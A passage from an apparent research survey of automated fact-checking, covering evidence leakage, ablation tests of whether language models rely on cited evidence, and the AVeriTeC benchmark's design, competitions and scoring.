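On Snopes, the evidence-only model had a macro F1 of 0.258 with leaked snippets and 0.260 with other snippets. The leaks made it predict "false" more often, which helped on the many false claims but hurt on the rest.

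Glockner and colleagues' BERT models also received the titles of the search results, some of which named a fact-checker or began with "FALSE". On all the PolitiFact test claims, the models scored 0.520 with the evidence alone and 0.526 with the claim added, a very small improvement.

An earlier fact-check is excellent evidence when the same claim circulates again. But if the evidence in a test of new claims includes published fact-checks of those claims, a system can score well by finding the verdicts. Such a system may be of little use when a false story first appears and no one has checked it yet.

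### Claims that no document contradicts

Removing the leaks alone would not make these tests realistic, because evidence that refutes a false claim often does not exist. One claim in Glockner and colleagues' paper is "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine." Before journalists looked into it, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The journalists showed that the claim relied on a false assumption, that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

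A document about vaccine ingredients does not mention killing sharks, so it is relevant to a claim about killing sharks only if the reader knows why people were making that claim. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a "source guarantee", an assurance that the evidence is the claimant's actual reason for the claim or concerns that reason.

To find out how often fact-checkers depend on this, they read the full articles on 100 false or misleading claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25, mostly because checking them involved images, scam websites or similar material. The table shows how the fact-checkers refuted the other 75.

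| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims | Needs the claimant's source |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the source or reasoning behind it does not support it | 35 | Yes |
| Find evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | No |
| Trace it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | Yes |
| Establish that no trustworthy evidence supports it | 5 | No |
| Rely entirely on expert statements | 1 | No |

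The journalists needed to know the claimant's source for 49 of the 75 claims (65%). They found evidence against the claim itself for only 27%. An example is the claim that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, "was never asked about coronavirus", which an interview transcript can refute.

Most research systems assume that such evidence exists and that searching with the claim's wording can find it. This works for FEVER claims like "Telemundo is an English-language television network", because an encyclopedia gives the network's actual language. It fails for a claim that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was about gas extraction. An article about the gas protest refutes the claim only if both describe the same event, and their wording suggests that they describe different ones.

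It can be hard to tell from a claim whether this problem will arise. No comparable statistics existed for the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate, though it looks like something official statistics could settle. The journalists rejected it because its source was a decade-old report.

Glockner and colleagues also surveyed 16 fact-checking datasets. None of the ten datasets with real-life false claims had evidence that was both sufficient for a verdict and free of leaks. LIAR-PLUS, for example, has sufficient evidence, but it comes from PolitiFact's own articles. AVeriTeC, a later dataset of real-world claims, has safeguards against leaks.

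The counts come from two American organisations and a small sample, so the proportions could differ elsewhere. The argument is also limited to systems that receive only the text of a claim. A system that also received the original post could follow its links and look for the source, much as a journalist would.

### Taking the evidence away from a language model

Large language models are far better than BERT at relating one text to another, but they also store many facts. So a correct verdict may come from the evidence, stored facts or both.

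*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims three times with the same prompt. The model got 81.0% right with no evidence and 87.3%, or four more claims, with evidence selected by people. When given poor evidence, found by TF-IDF (a search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones), it got only 38.1% right, 27 fewer claims than with no evidence.

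Opus clearly used the evidence, because its verdicts changed a great deal with the quality of the passages. But the useful evidence improved its verdicts only a little over those it gave from the claim alone. AVeriTeC's claims are older than the model, so it may have learned the facts, or even the published fact-checks, in training.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence it cites. They gave language models a claim and a set of sentences, then asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds.

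A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" when the relevant sentences are removed. In one example, Llama judged that a claim about the band Queen was supported and cited the right sentence. When that sentence was removed, Llama gave the same verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence.

If a₀ is the share of claims a model gets right at the start, and aᵣ is the share for which it still gives the original correct label after r rounds, then

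share of accuracy lost = 1 − aᵣ / a₀.

Ideally, a model should lose 100% here, because the original label is no longer justified. The test used only supported or refuted claims. The results on FEVER were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Lost after one round | Lost after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
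| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |

Llama still gave the original correct verdict for about 47% of all the claims after one round and for 27% after four. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy at the start but was the second least sensitive to losing its evidence.

Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence. The results for Gemini and Qwen don't support a conclusion that strong, since both had dropped nearly all their original verdicts by the fourth round. Many FEVER claims have more than one sentence that supports or refutes them, so a model can reasonably keep its verdict after losing one. It may also have cited the wrong sentence, so that the right one was still there after the cited one was removed. Both explanations are less convincing for Llama's behaviour after four rounds.

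The results were similar on three other datasets, covering scientific papers, climate change and COVID-19. The models lost between 37% and 80% of their accuracy after one round. After four, they had lost more than 92% in every case except Llama on the climate claims, where it lost 73%. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these numbers may not apply to the best current models.

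### Training a model to give up its verdict

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama on pairs of examples. The first example in each pair contained a claim with all its sentences and the correct verdict. The second left out the relevant sentences, so the correct answer was "not enough information". To avoid leaving useful evidence in the second example, they used three language models to look for relevant sentences that FEVER's annotators had missed.

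| Training | FEVER accuracy | Lost after one round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary training on claims with evidence | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| Training with and without the evidence | 95.7% | 99.1% |

Ordinary training produced the most accurate model, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have chosen it, but it hardly ever changed its verdict when the evidence was removed. It may have relied on stored knowledge, or it may have learned not to answer "not enough information". Deng and colleagues had excluded all claims with that label, so ordinary training never gave the model an example in which it was the right answer.

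The near-perfect score after training on pairs is not very surprising, because the test closely resembles the training. The skill did carry over to new subjects, with losses of 92% to 96% after one round on the other three datasets. The model's initial accuracy on the scientific and COVID-19 claims was within a percentage point of what ordinary training achieved, but on the climate claims it was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training.

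### Right verdict, wrong evidence

A model can also reach the correct verdict while citing text that does not justify it. In one example from *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026), a model correctly judged a claim to be supported but cited a passage that gave a different date. Other citations are only about the same subject as the claim, or combine details from documents about different events.

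Dey and Collomosse measured how often this happens with the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP). A separate program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compares each claim that a model calls supported with the passage it cites. Then

WSP = number of "supported" verdicts whose cited text implies the claim / number of "supported" verdicts.

The tests covered three small language models and several datasets, including FEVER and DP, a set of claims with evidence retrieved from several documents. A verdict without a usable citation counts against the model.

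| Model | FEVER accuracy | FEVER WSP | DP accuracy | DP WSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 68.7% | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 47.8% | 67.4% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7% | 49.7% | 61.9% | 37.2% |

On DP, Llama was the most accurate model, getting 67.4% of the verdicts right, but it had the worst citations. By this measure, fewer than a third of its "supported" verdicts were based on adequate text.

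The measure overstates the problem, however. On FEVER and SciFact (a set of scientific claims), human labels show which claims the evidence really supports. When the models correctly gave a "supported" verdict, the program approved the citation only 58.5% of the time. It also approved 8.2% of the citations for claims that the evidence did not support. If its error rates were the same on DP, Llama's WSP of 29.7% would mean that the evidence supported about 43% of the claims Llama labeled "supported".

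A different check supports the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a sample of 100 citations from Qwen3-4B and versions of it with extra checking steps. From its answers, Dey and Collomosse estimate that 58% of "supported" verdicts overall, and 45% of those on DP, had adequate citations.

WSP counts all "supported" verdicts, including wrong ones, so it doesn't directly measure the share of correct verdicts with bad evidence. A model can also improve its WSP by calling fewer claims supported. Dey and Collomosse therefore recommend reporting it together with accuracy.

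Their own remedy splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds text for each part, and then checks the text against the whole claim. On DP, this raised Llama's WSP from 29.7% to 68.1% but lowered its accuracy from 67.4% to 53.8%, so both measures are needed to judge it. Accuracy fell partly because the method lost verdicts that had been right without good evidence, and partly because it rejected claims that the evidence did support. Checking the parts without returning to the whole claim cut Gemma's accuracy on FEVER from 88.7% to 61.1%, and adding the final check brought it back to 78.7%.

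Strict citation rules can also discard good verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues examined the 33 claims that their system labelled "not enough information" despite having complete evidence. The language model itself gave that label to 15 of them. It gave the other 18 a definite verdict, but the program overturned it because the model's reply did not meet the rules on supporting evidence. On AVeriTeC, these rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

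### A procedure for testing a system

Five runs on the same claims can show whether a system uses its evidence. The table illustrates the runs with the false claim that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy.

| Run | Input | Answer from a system that relies on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | The claim | Not enough information |
| Evidence only | Figures of 5.64 million for the UK and 5.03 million for Italy | None, since there is no claim to judge |
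| Both | The claim and these figures | Refuted |
| Evidence swapped | The claim, with Italy's figure changed to 564,000 | Supported |
| Evidence removed | The claim and the rest of the document, without the figures | Not enough information |

The claim-only score is the baseline for runs with evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) uses this baseline to estimate how much language models rely on stored knowledge. Requiring a definite verdict in the claim-only run helps, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to give the correct verdict. A high claim-only score makes good results with evidence weaker proof that the model used the evidence, though it is not a fault in itself.

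To test a system trained on labelled claims with evidence alone, the tester has to train a second model on the evidence and labels, without the claims. If that model does much better than always choosing the most common label, the tester should check whether the evidence gives away the verdict, first by removing pages published after the claim and then by searching the rest for words such as "hoax" and the names of fact-checkers. A general-purpose language model needs no new training, but the tester has to ask it to guess the verdict on a claim it hasn't been shown.

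The run with both inputs should then clearly beat the claim-only and evidence-only runs. If it doesn't, the system may not be using one of its inputs, or the evidence may be too poor to help.

Swapping the evidence is the most demanding test, because the model can't get the right answer from the claim's wording or from stored facts. FEVER's symmetric test set applies this principle. A tester can also substitute evidence about an unrelated claim, in which case the model should answer "not enough information".

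In the removal run, deleting only the sentences the system cited may leave other good evidence behind, so the tester should read what remains or repeat the deletion as Deng and colleagues did. The system must also be able to answer "not enough information" and should have been trained on examples of that answer.

Everything but the evidence should stay the same between runs, including the prompt. Details such as the date can affect a verdict, so *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) adds the date and the surrounding text in separate steps and tests each with several kinds of evidence. Each run also needs repeating, since Pavlíček and colleagues found that a language model could give different verdicts for identical requests. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs, a 5% change after removing the evidence is little reason to think the model used it.

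## Verifying real claims from the open web: AVeriTeC, 2023 to 2026

A realistic test of web-based fact-checking needs evidence that was available when people made the claims, and a way to tell whether a system found it. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduced a dataset meant to provide both, with 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Competitions in 2024 and 2025 were based on this dataset, and one in 2026 was based on a companion dataset with images.

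### How people built the dataset

Annotators worked from published fact-checks. The first annotator extracted the main claim and added any context a reader would need, such as the country in "we have 21 million unemployed". The second annotator broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. The answers could come from pages the fact-check linked to or from a Google search limited to pages from before the claim, but not from the fact-check itself.

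A third annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave a verdict based on them. This blind check tests whether the evidence is sufficient without the original article. If the two verdicts differed, two new people repeated the work, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if those two also disagreed. About a quarter of the claims they kept had needed the second round. The check makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes claims that people find hard to settle, so scores on AVeriTeC may overstate how well a system would do on all the claims that reach a fact-checker.

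The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last verdict covers claims that sources legitimately disagree about, and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out.

To measure agreement, a second group of annotators repeated the question-and-answer work for 100 claims. The result was a kappa of 0.619. Kappa measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce, and the version used here, with four labels, is

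κ = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4),

where p is the share of claims that got the same verdict both times. A kappa of 0.619 therefore means agreement on about 71% of claims. A system that departs from the official verdict is not always wrong, since people who had the same fact-check to work from also differed on more than a quarter of the claims.

The date limit reduces temporal leaks but doesn't eliminate them. Google's date for a page is sometimes wrong, and about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the claim.

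### One claim through a full system

In November 2020, the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators' evidence consists of three questions and answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were total US greenhouse gas emissions in 2007? | 7,371 million metric tons |
| When did they drop? | In 2017, they were 6,472.3 million metric tons |
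| Did they rise after 2017? | Yes, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018 |

The official verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", is debatable. Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, and a 3.4% rise in all greenhouse gases would have undone only about a quarter of that. A system that answered "supported" would get no credit, although that answer would be reasonable.

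HerO, which came second in the 2024 competition, is a good example of how a program might check such a claim. Yoon, Jung and colleagues built it from open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, and in *HerO at AVeriTeC* (2024) they tested its parts separately on the development set. The details about Griffith's claim below illustrate the steps and are not HerO's output.

HerO searches a "knowledge store", a set of web pages that the competition's organisers collected for each claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 955 documents per claim. These include the annotators' sources and some deliberate distractors.

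First, a language model writes eight passages of the kind that might appear in a fact-check of the claim. They may contain mistakes, but they supply search terms that the claim lacks. For Griffith's claim, they might mention carbon dioxide, power stations or particular years. HerO combines these passages with the claim, searches the store using BM25, a keyword-matching formula similar to TF-IDF, and keeps 10,000 sentences.

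HerO then re-ranks these sentences by meaning. An embedding model, g, gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The list for the query is the average of those for the claim, c, and the eight passages, d₁ to d₈:

v = ( g(c) + g(d₁) + … + g(d₈) ) / 9.

The ten sentences closest to v become the evidence. A sentence about a fall in carbon pollution could rank highly even without the words "greenhouse emissions".

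Yoon and colleagues measured how closely the retrieved sentences matched the annotators' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on shared words.

| Search method | Match with annotators' answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword search with the claim | 0.187 |
| Keyword search, then re-ranking by embedding | 0.260 |
| The same, with the eight invented passages | 0.280 |

Re-ranking produced most of the improvement. Retrieval took about 6 of the 6.6 hours that HerO needed for 500 claims.

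Next, a smaller language model writes a question for each of the ten sentences, with the sentence as the answer. Giving this model the claim as well as the sentence raised the match with the annotators' questions from 0.421 to 0.494. The questions put the evidence into the format required for the competition's scoring and may help the next model relate each sentence to the claim. They can't bring in new evidence, because the search is already over.

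Most other teams in 2024 wrote questions first and then searched for the answers, and many of the top teams considered this essential. For Griffith's claim, asking whether emissions rose after 2017 could turn up a page that a search for "reducing greenhouse emissions" would miss.

Finally, a large language model reads the ten questions and answers, writes a justification and gives the verdict. With ten worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B got 54.0% of verdicts right. Fine-tuning it on AVeriTeC's training claims raised this to 75.2%.

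The 2025 winner has a simpler design. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, split the web pages into passages of up to 2,048 characters and search by embedding alone, with the claim as the query. From the 40 closest passages, the system selects ten, at each step choosing the one with the highest value of

0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × similarity to the closest passage already chosen.

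The second term discourages repetition. Without it, all ten passages for Griffith's claim might describe the decline up to 2017 and leave out the rise in 2018. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, then writes the questions and answers and rates each of the four verdicts from 1 to 5 in one response.

Ullrich and Drchal attribute their success mainly to the amount of text the model receives, which is up to 60,000 characters of passages with their surrounding text. They did not test this separately, but results from Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, support it. In HerO 2, the successor to HerO, ten whole documents covered an average of 52.2% of the facts in the annotators' evidence, compared with 37.4% for ten sentences. Summarising the documents and rewriting the summaries as direct answers raised coverage to 55.6%.

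### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Of the test claims in the 2025 competition, 71.9% are refuted, largely because journalists tend to check claims that look false. A program that always answers "refuted" therefore gets 71.9% of the verdicts right without looking anything up. To prevent this, the AVeriTeC score counts a verdict only if the system also submits adequate evidence:

AVeriTeC score = claims with a correct verdict and adequate evidence / all claims.

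In 2023 and 2024, evidence was judged "adequate" by how much its wording overlapped with the annotators' evidence. A program compared each of the system's first ten question-answer pairs with each of the annotators' pairs using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. It matched the pairs one to one to maximize the total score, then divided that total by the number of annotators' pairs. The resulting evidence score had to be at least 0.25. Suppose a system's evidence on Griffith's claim matches two of the annotators' three pairs with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and doesn't match the third. Its evidence score is 0.9 / 3 = 0.30, so a correct verdict would count.

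For 2025, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, switched to Ev2R, a method in which a language model acts as the judge. It breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and decides which of them the system's evidence supports:

evidence recall = annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports / all the annotators' facts.

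A system got credit for its verdict only if its evidence recall exceeded 0.5. If the evidence on Griffith's claim breaks down into four facts (the two totals, a three-year decline and the rise in 2018), a system needs to find at least three of them. One that found only the totals would score exactly 0.5 and get no credit.

A system's AVeriTeC score can be much lower than its plain accuracy. HerO got 75.2% of verdicts right on the development set but had an AVeriTeC score of 57.8%, because for 87 of the 500 claims it gave the correct verdict with evidence that fell short of the threshold.

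The next table compares plain accuracy on the development set, where 61.0% of claims are refuted, with AVeriTeC scores from the competitions. The figures for InFact, the 2024 winner, and ClaimCheck, a system built on small models, come from *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025).

| System | Plain accuracy, development set | AVeriTeC score, competition |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted", no evidence | 61.0% | 0% |
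| HerO | 75.2% | 57% (2024) |
| InFact | 72.4% | 63% (2024) |
| HerO 2 | 69.2% | 27% (2025) |
| ClaimCheck | 62.6% | Did not enter |

ClaimCheck's accuracy is only 1.6 points, or eight claims, higher than always answering "refuted" would give. GPT-4o with no evidence got 53.2%. Before fine-tuning, the small model that gives ClaimCheck's verdicts was right only 28.0% of the time. Putta and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning tend to answer "not enough evidence" even when there is enough. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may therefore come from learning that most claims in AVeriTeC are refuted, rather than from using evidence better.

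Yoon and colleagues' 2025 results also suggest this. Their three fine-tuned models had accuracies from 58.8% to 69.2%, but F1 scores all between 0.38 and 0.39. F1 scores that low must be macro F1, given the accuracies, so the most accurate model was no better than the least accurate when the four verdicts are weighted equally.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran three versions of their original 2023 system, which used much weaker models than these.

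| Version | Evidence score | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.11 | 2% |
| Google search | 0.21 | 15% |
| Annotators' evidence | 1.00 | 49% |

The first version answered every question with "No answer could be found", so it nearly always failed the evidence threshold, and its 2% score does not measure how often its verdicts were right. The 49% is a better measure of verdict accuracy, because every claim passes the threshold when the system has the annotators' evidence. The system was still right less often than a program that always answers "refuted".

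The cause was a crude final step, in which a BERT model classified each question-answer pair separately. A fixed rule then gave the verdict "conflicting evidence" if one pair supported the claim and another refuted it. This could work for Griffith's claim, but BERT often misclassified background information as a refutation. Only 10% of the claims labelled "conflicting evidence" should have had that label.

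The evidence threshold does not check that the verdict follows from the evidence. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a system tuned to favour "refuted" has an advantage as long as its evidence is adequate. A system that found adequate evidence for half of all claims, ignored it and always answered "refuted" would score about 36% on the 2025 claims, more than the winner did.

### Three competitions with different rules

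The winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33.17% in 2025, then rose to 54.55% in 2026. The claims, the evidence scoring and the permitted models all changed over that period, so the scores are not evidence that systems got worse and then recovered.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,215, text | 1,000, text | 352, text with images |
| Share refuted | About 64% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
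| Evidence judged by | Word overlap | Language model | Language model, including images |
| Evidence threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Models allowed | Any | Open-weight, on one GPU, one minute per claim | Any |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
| Winner | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

The winners' leads over the baselines are not comparable either, because the 2024 baseline was close to the original 2023 system and the 2025 baseline was a smaller, faster version of HerO.

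Ullrich and Drchal reprint the organisers' results for the 2025 systems under both scoring methods, which isolates the effect of that change.

| 2025 system | Score with word overlap | Score with Ev2R |
|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Drchal's system | 41% | 33% |
| HerO 2 | 45% | 27% |
| EFC | 49% | 20% |
| Organisers' baseline | 50% | 20% |

The old method would have ranked the baseline first on the same claims and the actual winner behind several other systems. The winners were surprised because they had ranked fourth during development.

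The claims probably became harder too. Under Ev2R, Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 42% on the development set, whose claims date from 2020, but 33% on the test claims from 2024. The limit on which models teams could use seems to have mattered less. When Akhtar and colleagues put GPT-4o into the winning system, its score fell to 26.9%, and with GPT-4o mini it scored 31.8%. But they had not adapted the system to either model, so a team free to design around a large model might have done much better.

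In the 2024 results, a date error affected some of the 1,215 newest claims by adding pages published after the claim, including fact-checks, to the knowledge store. The winner scored 64% on the newest claims and 61% on the others, so the leak probably had little effect on its result. The gap was larger for Ullrich and Drchal's earlier system, which scored 55% and 45%, but some systems that used Google instead of the store also did slightly better on the newest claims.

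*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third competition, in which claims combine text and images, such as a photograph with a statement about what it shows. If the annotators' evidence includes an image, the system must supply one that the judge rates at least 8 out of 10 for similarity to it. The winning team, HUMANE, which had also built HerO, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and finished only three claims ahead of the runner-up.

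Cao and colleagues looked for signs that systems were relying on stored knowledge by comparing results on claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended. HUMANE scored 53% on the 330 older claims and 73% on the 22 newer ones. A system that depended on stored facts should have done worse on the newer claims, but 22 claims are too few to be conclusive, and evidence about recent events may be easier to find.

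Systems in all three competitions did poorly on the two rarer verdicts. In 2025, no system scored above 10% on claims with either label. Only 17 claims were labelled conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, and the winner got one of them right. Griffith's claim is of this kind, so a system that did well overall would still probably get it wrong. Some teams did not try to predict these verdicts. Papelo, which came fifth in 2024, prevented its system from using them because the language model chose them too often.

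### Where the search for evidence fails

In 2023, Schlichtkrull and colleagues manually examined 20 claims from the development set to find out how often a search finds the necessary evidence. Akhtar and colleagues later tried other search terms for the same claims.

| Google search terms | Claims with the evidence found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 |
| The claim and machine-written questions | 9 |
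| The annotators' questions | 16 |
| All the searches used to build the knowledge store | 19 |

The evidence was nearly always online, and the hard part was knowing what to search for. The annotators knew what to ask because they had read the fact-checking article, which doesn't exist when a new claim first appears.

Systems that use the knowledge store avoid part of this difficulty. The organisers built it using searches based on the annotators' questions and answers, then added the pages the annotators had used. Ullrich and Drchal could win in 2025 using only the claim as a query because others had already done the harder searches. Their result doesn't show that the claim alone would be enough as a query on the open web, and they list live search as future work. Papelo's system searched Google directly and was still competitive, scoring 48% in 2024.

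A fact-checking system can find the right page and still fail to extract its text. Papelo's developers found that the organisers' software had failed to extract the text correctly from at least one of the annotators' sources for 297 of the 500 development claims. Dunamu-ml added text from PDFs and transcripts of YouTube videos, and had the best evidence retrieval in 2024. In 2025, only 593 of an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim yielded usable text. In 2026, HUMANE extracted the pages again with software that controls a web browser, which gave it 24.4% more text about the written part of the test claims.

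Systems can also make mistakes after finding evidence. ClaimCheck filters its search results for relevance, and for 28.4% of claims it discarded all of them. When Putta and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts, they found that the language model had often interpreted useful evidence correctly but still chosen the wrong label. For a claim about fake bank cards sent to Santander customers, the model found no supporting evidence in one answer and labelled the claim refuted. This is the closed-world mistake of treating missing evidence as disproof, which can happen with web search as well as with knowledge graphs.

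ClaimCheck avoids some of these steps when it finds a fact-check of the same claim published before the claim's recorded date. It found one for 15.8% of the claims, which raised its overall accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6%. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.1 points, but its results table supports only 2.8.

### Can a program judge the evidence?

The AVeriTeC score depends on how well it tests the evidence, and the original test was poor. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the evidence that two groups of annotators had collected for the same claims and found an average word-overlap score of 0.22. The passing threshold was 0.25, so one person's evidence would often have failed when compared with another's.

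The two annotators often reached the same verdict using different evidence. On a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one found that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, and the other found that its average consumption per person was 7.1 litres. Both facts are useful, but they share so little wording that one could score poorly when compared with the other. Other evidence scored highly for similar wording even though its numbers contradicted the annotators'. Submitting the same question more than once could also raise a system's score slightly.

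In each competition, participants rated samples of the evidence for coverage (how much of the annotators' evidence it contained) and relevance to the claim. The table shows how strongly the automatic scores correlated with these ratings.

| Comparison with human ratings | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 2024 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ev2R, 2025 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Ev2R with images, 2026 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
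| A second human rater, 2026 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Ev2R is clearly better than word overlap, although its correlations look low. About 0.5 is a more realistic target for them than 1, because human raters also agreed with each other only moderately.

The automatic scores agreed much less with human ratings for the 2026 winner, HUMANE, with a correlation of only 0.06 on evidence coverage. HUMANE submitted only text, while the annotators' evidence sometimes included the image from the claim. The human raters often considered that image unnecessary, but the automatic judge counted it as missing. HUMANE's score of 54.55% is therefore a doubtful measure of how often it had adequate evidence.

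The rankings are more trustworthy than the individual scores. Cao and colleagues report that human ratings put the 2026 systems in largely the same order as the competition did. In 2025, Ullrich and Drchal's system received an average coverage rating of 3.6 out of 5, while every other system rated received 2.9 or less. This supports their win, although the sample was small.

Even a perfect measure of coverage would penalise a system for finding good evidence that the annotators had not used. In 2025, raters gave about 18% of the samples the lowest mark for coverage, but they judged nearly 80% of all samples to be mostly or very relevant. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggested in 2023 that organisers could collect several sets of evidence for each claim and compare a system's evidence with the closest set. They also proposed asking people whether the evidence was enough for a verdict, as in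 the blind check used to build the dataset. Asking people would test the evidence more directly but would cost more.

Neither automatic method checks that a system's answers agree with the web pages it cites. In 2024, the organisers used a program to flag answers that the cited pages might not support, then read 20 flagged answers from each of the top four teams. The pages supported all 20 of the winner's answers and 19 of HerO's, but only 12 of Dunamu-ml's. The share of supported answers may be higher overall, since the organisers read only flagged ones.

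### Claims about numbers

In 2025, numerical claims had the lowest scores of any type, even though a program can compare a claimed figure with an official one, and Akhtar and colleagues describe such claims as more straightforward to verify than others. The table shows the two winners' AVeriTeC scores.

| Type of claim | 2024 winner | 2025 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 64% | 49% |
| Event or property | 64% | 40% |
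| Cause | 64% | 41% |
| Someone's position on an issue | 58% | 46% |
| Number | 58% | 17% |

Akhtar and colleagues think the new evidence scoring probably contributed to this. Under the old method, a sentence with the wrong number could still pass if its wording was right, whereas Ev2R checks whether the evidence supports each fact. If so, the 2024 scores may not have shown how often systems retrieved the wrong figures. The smaller models used in 2025 may also have been worse at arithmetic. Numerical claims made up 38.8% of the 2025 test set, so difficulty with them strongly affected the overall scores.

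CheckThat!, an annual series of fact-checking competitions, has a separate task for these claims. The task includes claims with implicit quantities or dates (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*). Griffith's claim would qualify even though it contains no number, because checking it means comparing emissions in different years.

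The 2025 task mainly assessed whether the verdicts were correct. The 2026 version also assesses reasoning, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026). For each training claim, the organisers supply evidence and 20 attempts by GPT-4o mini to reason from that evidence to a verdict. Competitors train a system to rank such attempts and take the final verdict from the highest-ranked ones. The claims are in English, Spanish and Arabic.

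The placings depend on two measures, macro F1 for the verdicts and recall at five, which is the share of useful attempts that the system places in its top five. If 4 of 20 attempts are useful and the top five includes 3 of them, recall at five is 75%.

Ranking several attempts can help when a model reasons correctly only some of the time. If 8 of 20 attempts reach the right verdict, picking one at random succeeds 40% of the time, while a perfect ranking always succeeds. But if all 20 make the same mistake, such as comparing a monthly figure with an annual one, ranking them can't help. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, examines whether splitting a claim into smaller claims improves the ranking. Griffith's claim, for example, might be split into the claims that emissions fell between 2007 and 2017 and that they did not rise afterwards.

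The task is narrower than AVeriTeC because the organisers supply the evidence, although competitors can also search the full collection. It also measures reasoning only indirectly, because attempts are labelled useful if they lead to the correct verdict. An attempt that reads the wrong row of a table could count as useful if a second error cancels out the first.

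## Web search against an archive of fact-checks: 15 language models on PolitiFact claims

The AVeriTeC organisers tried to keep published fact-checks out of the evidence. But many claims are repeats of old ones, and for these an earlier fact-check is the most useful search result. Curated retrieval looks for such fact-checks in a selected archive instead of on the open web.

Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues compared the two approaches in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025). They collected 24,611 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024, and tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Nine standard models judged 12,275 of the claims. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two OpenAI models with built-in web search cost more to run, so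 they judged a subset of 6,137 claims. The researchers also turned on Google search for two of the Gemini models. The scores below are all for the smaller set, where the standard models did about as well as on the larger one.

Each model received the claim, the speaker's name and definitions of PolitiFact's six labels. It could abstain by answering "not enough information", which counted as a miss for the claim's correct label. Choosing between labels can take fine judgement, and a model that confused "false" with "pants on fire" was marked wrong. PolitiFact gave "false" to a claim that all McDonald's french fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, but "pants on fire" to a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos satanic.

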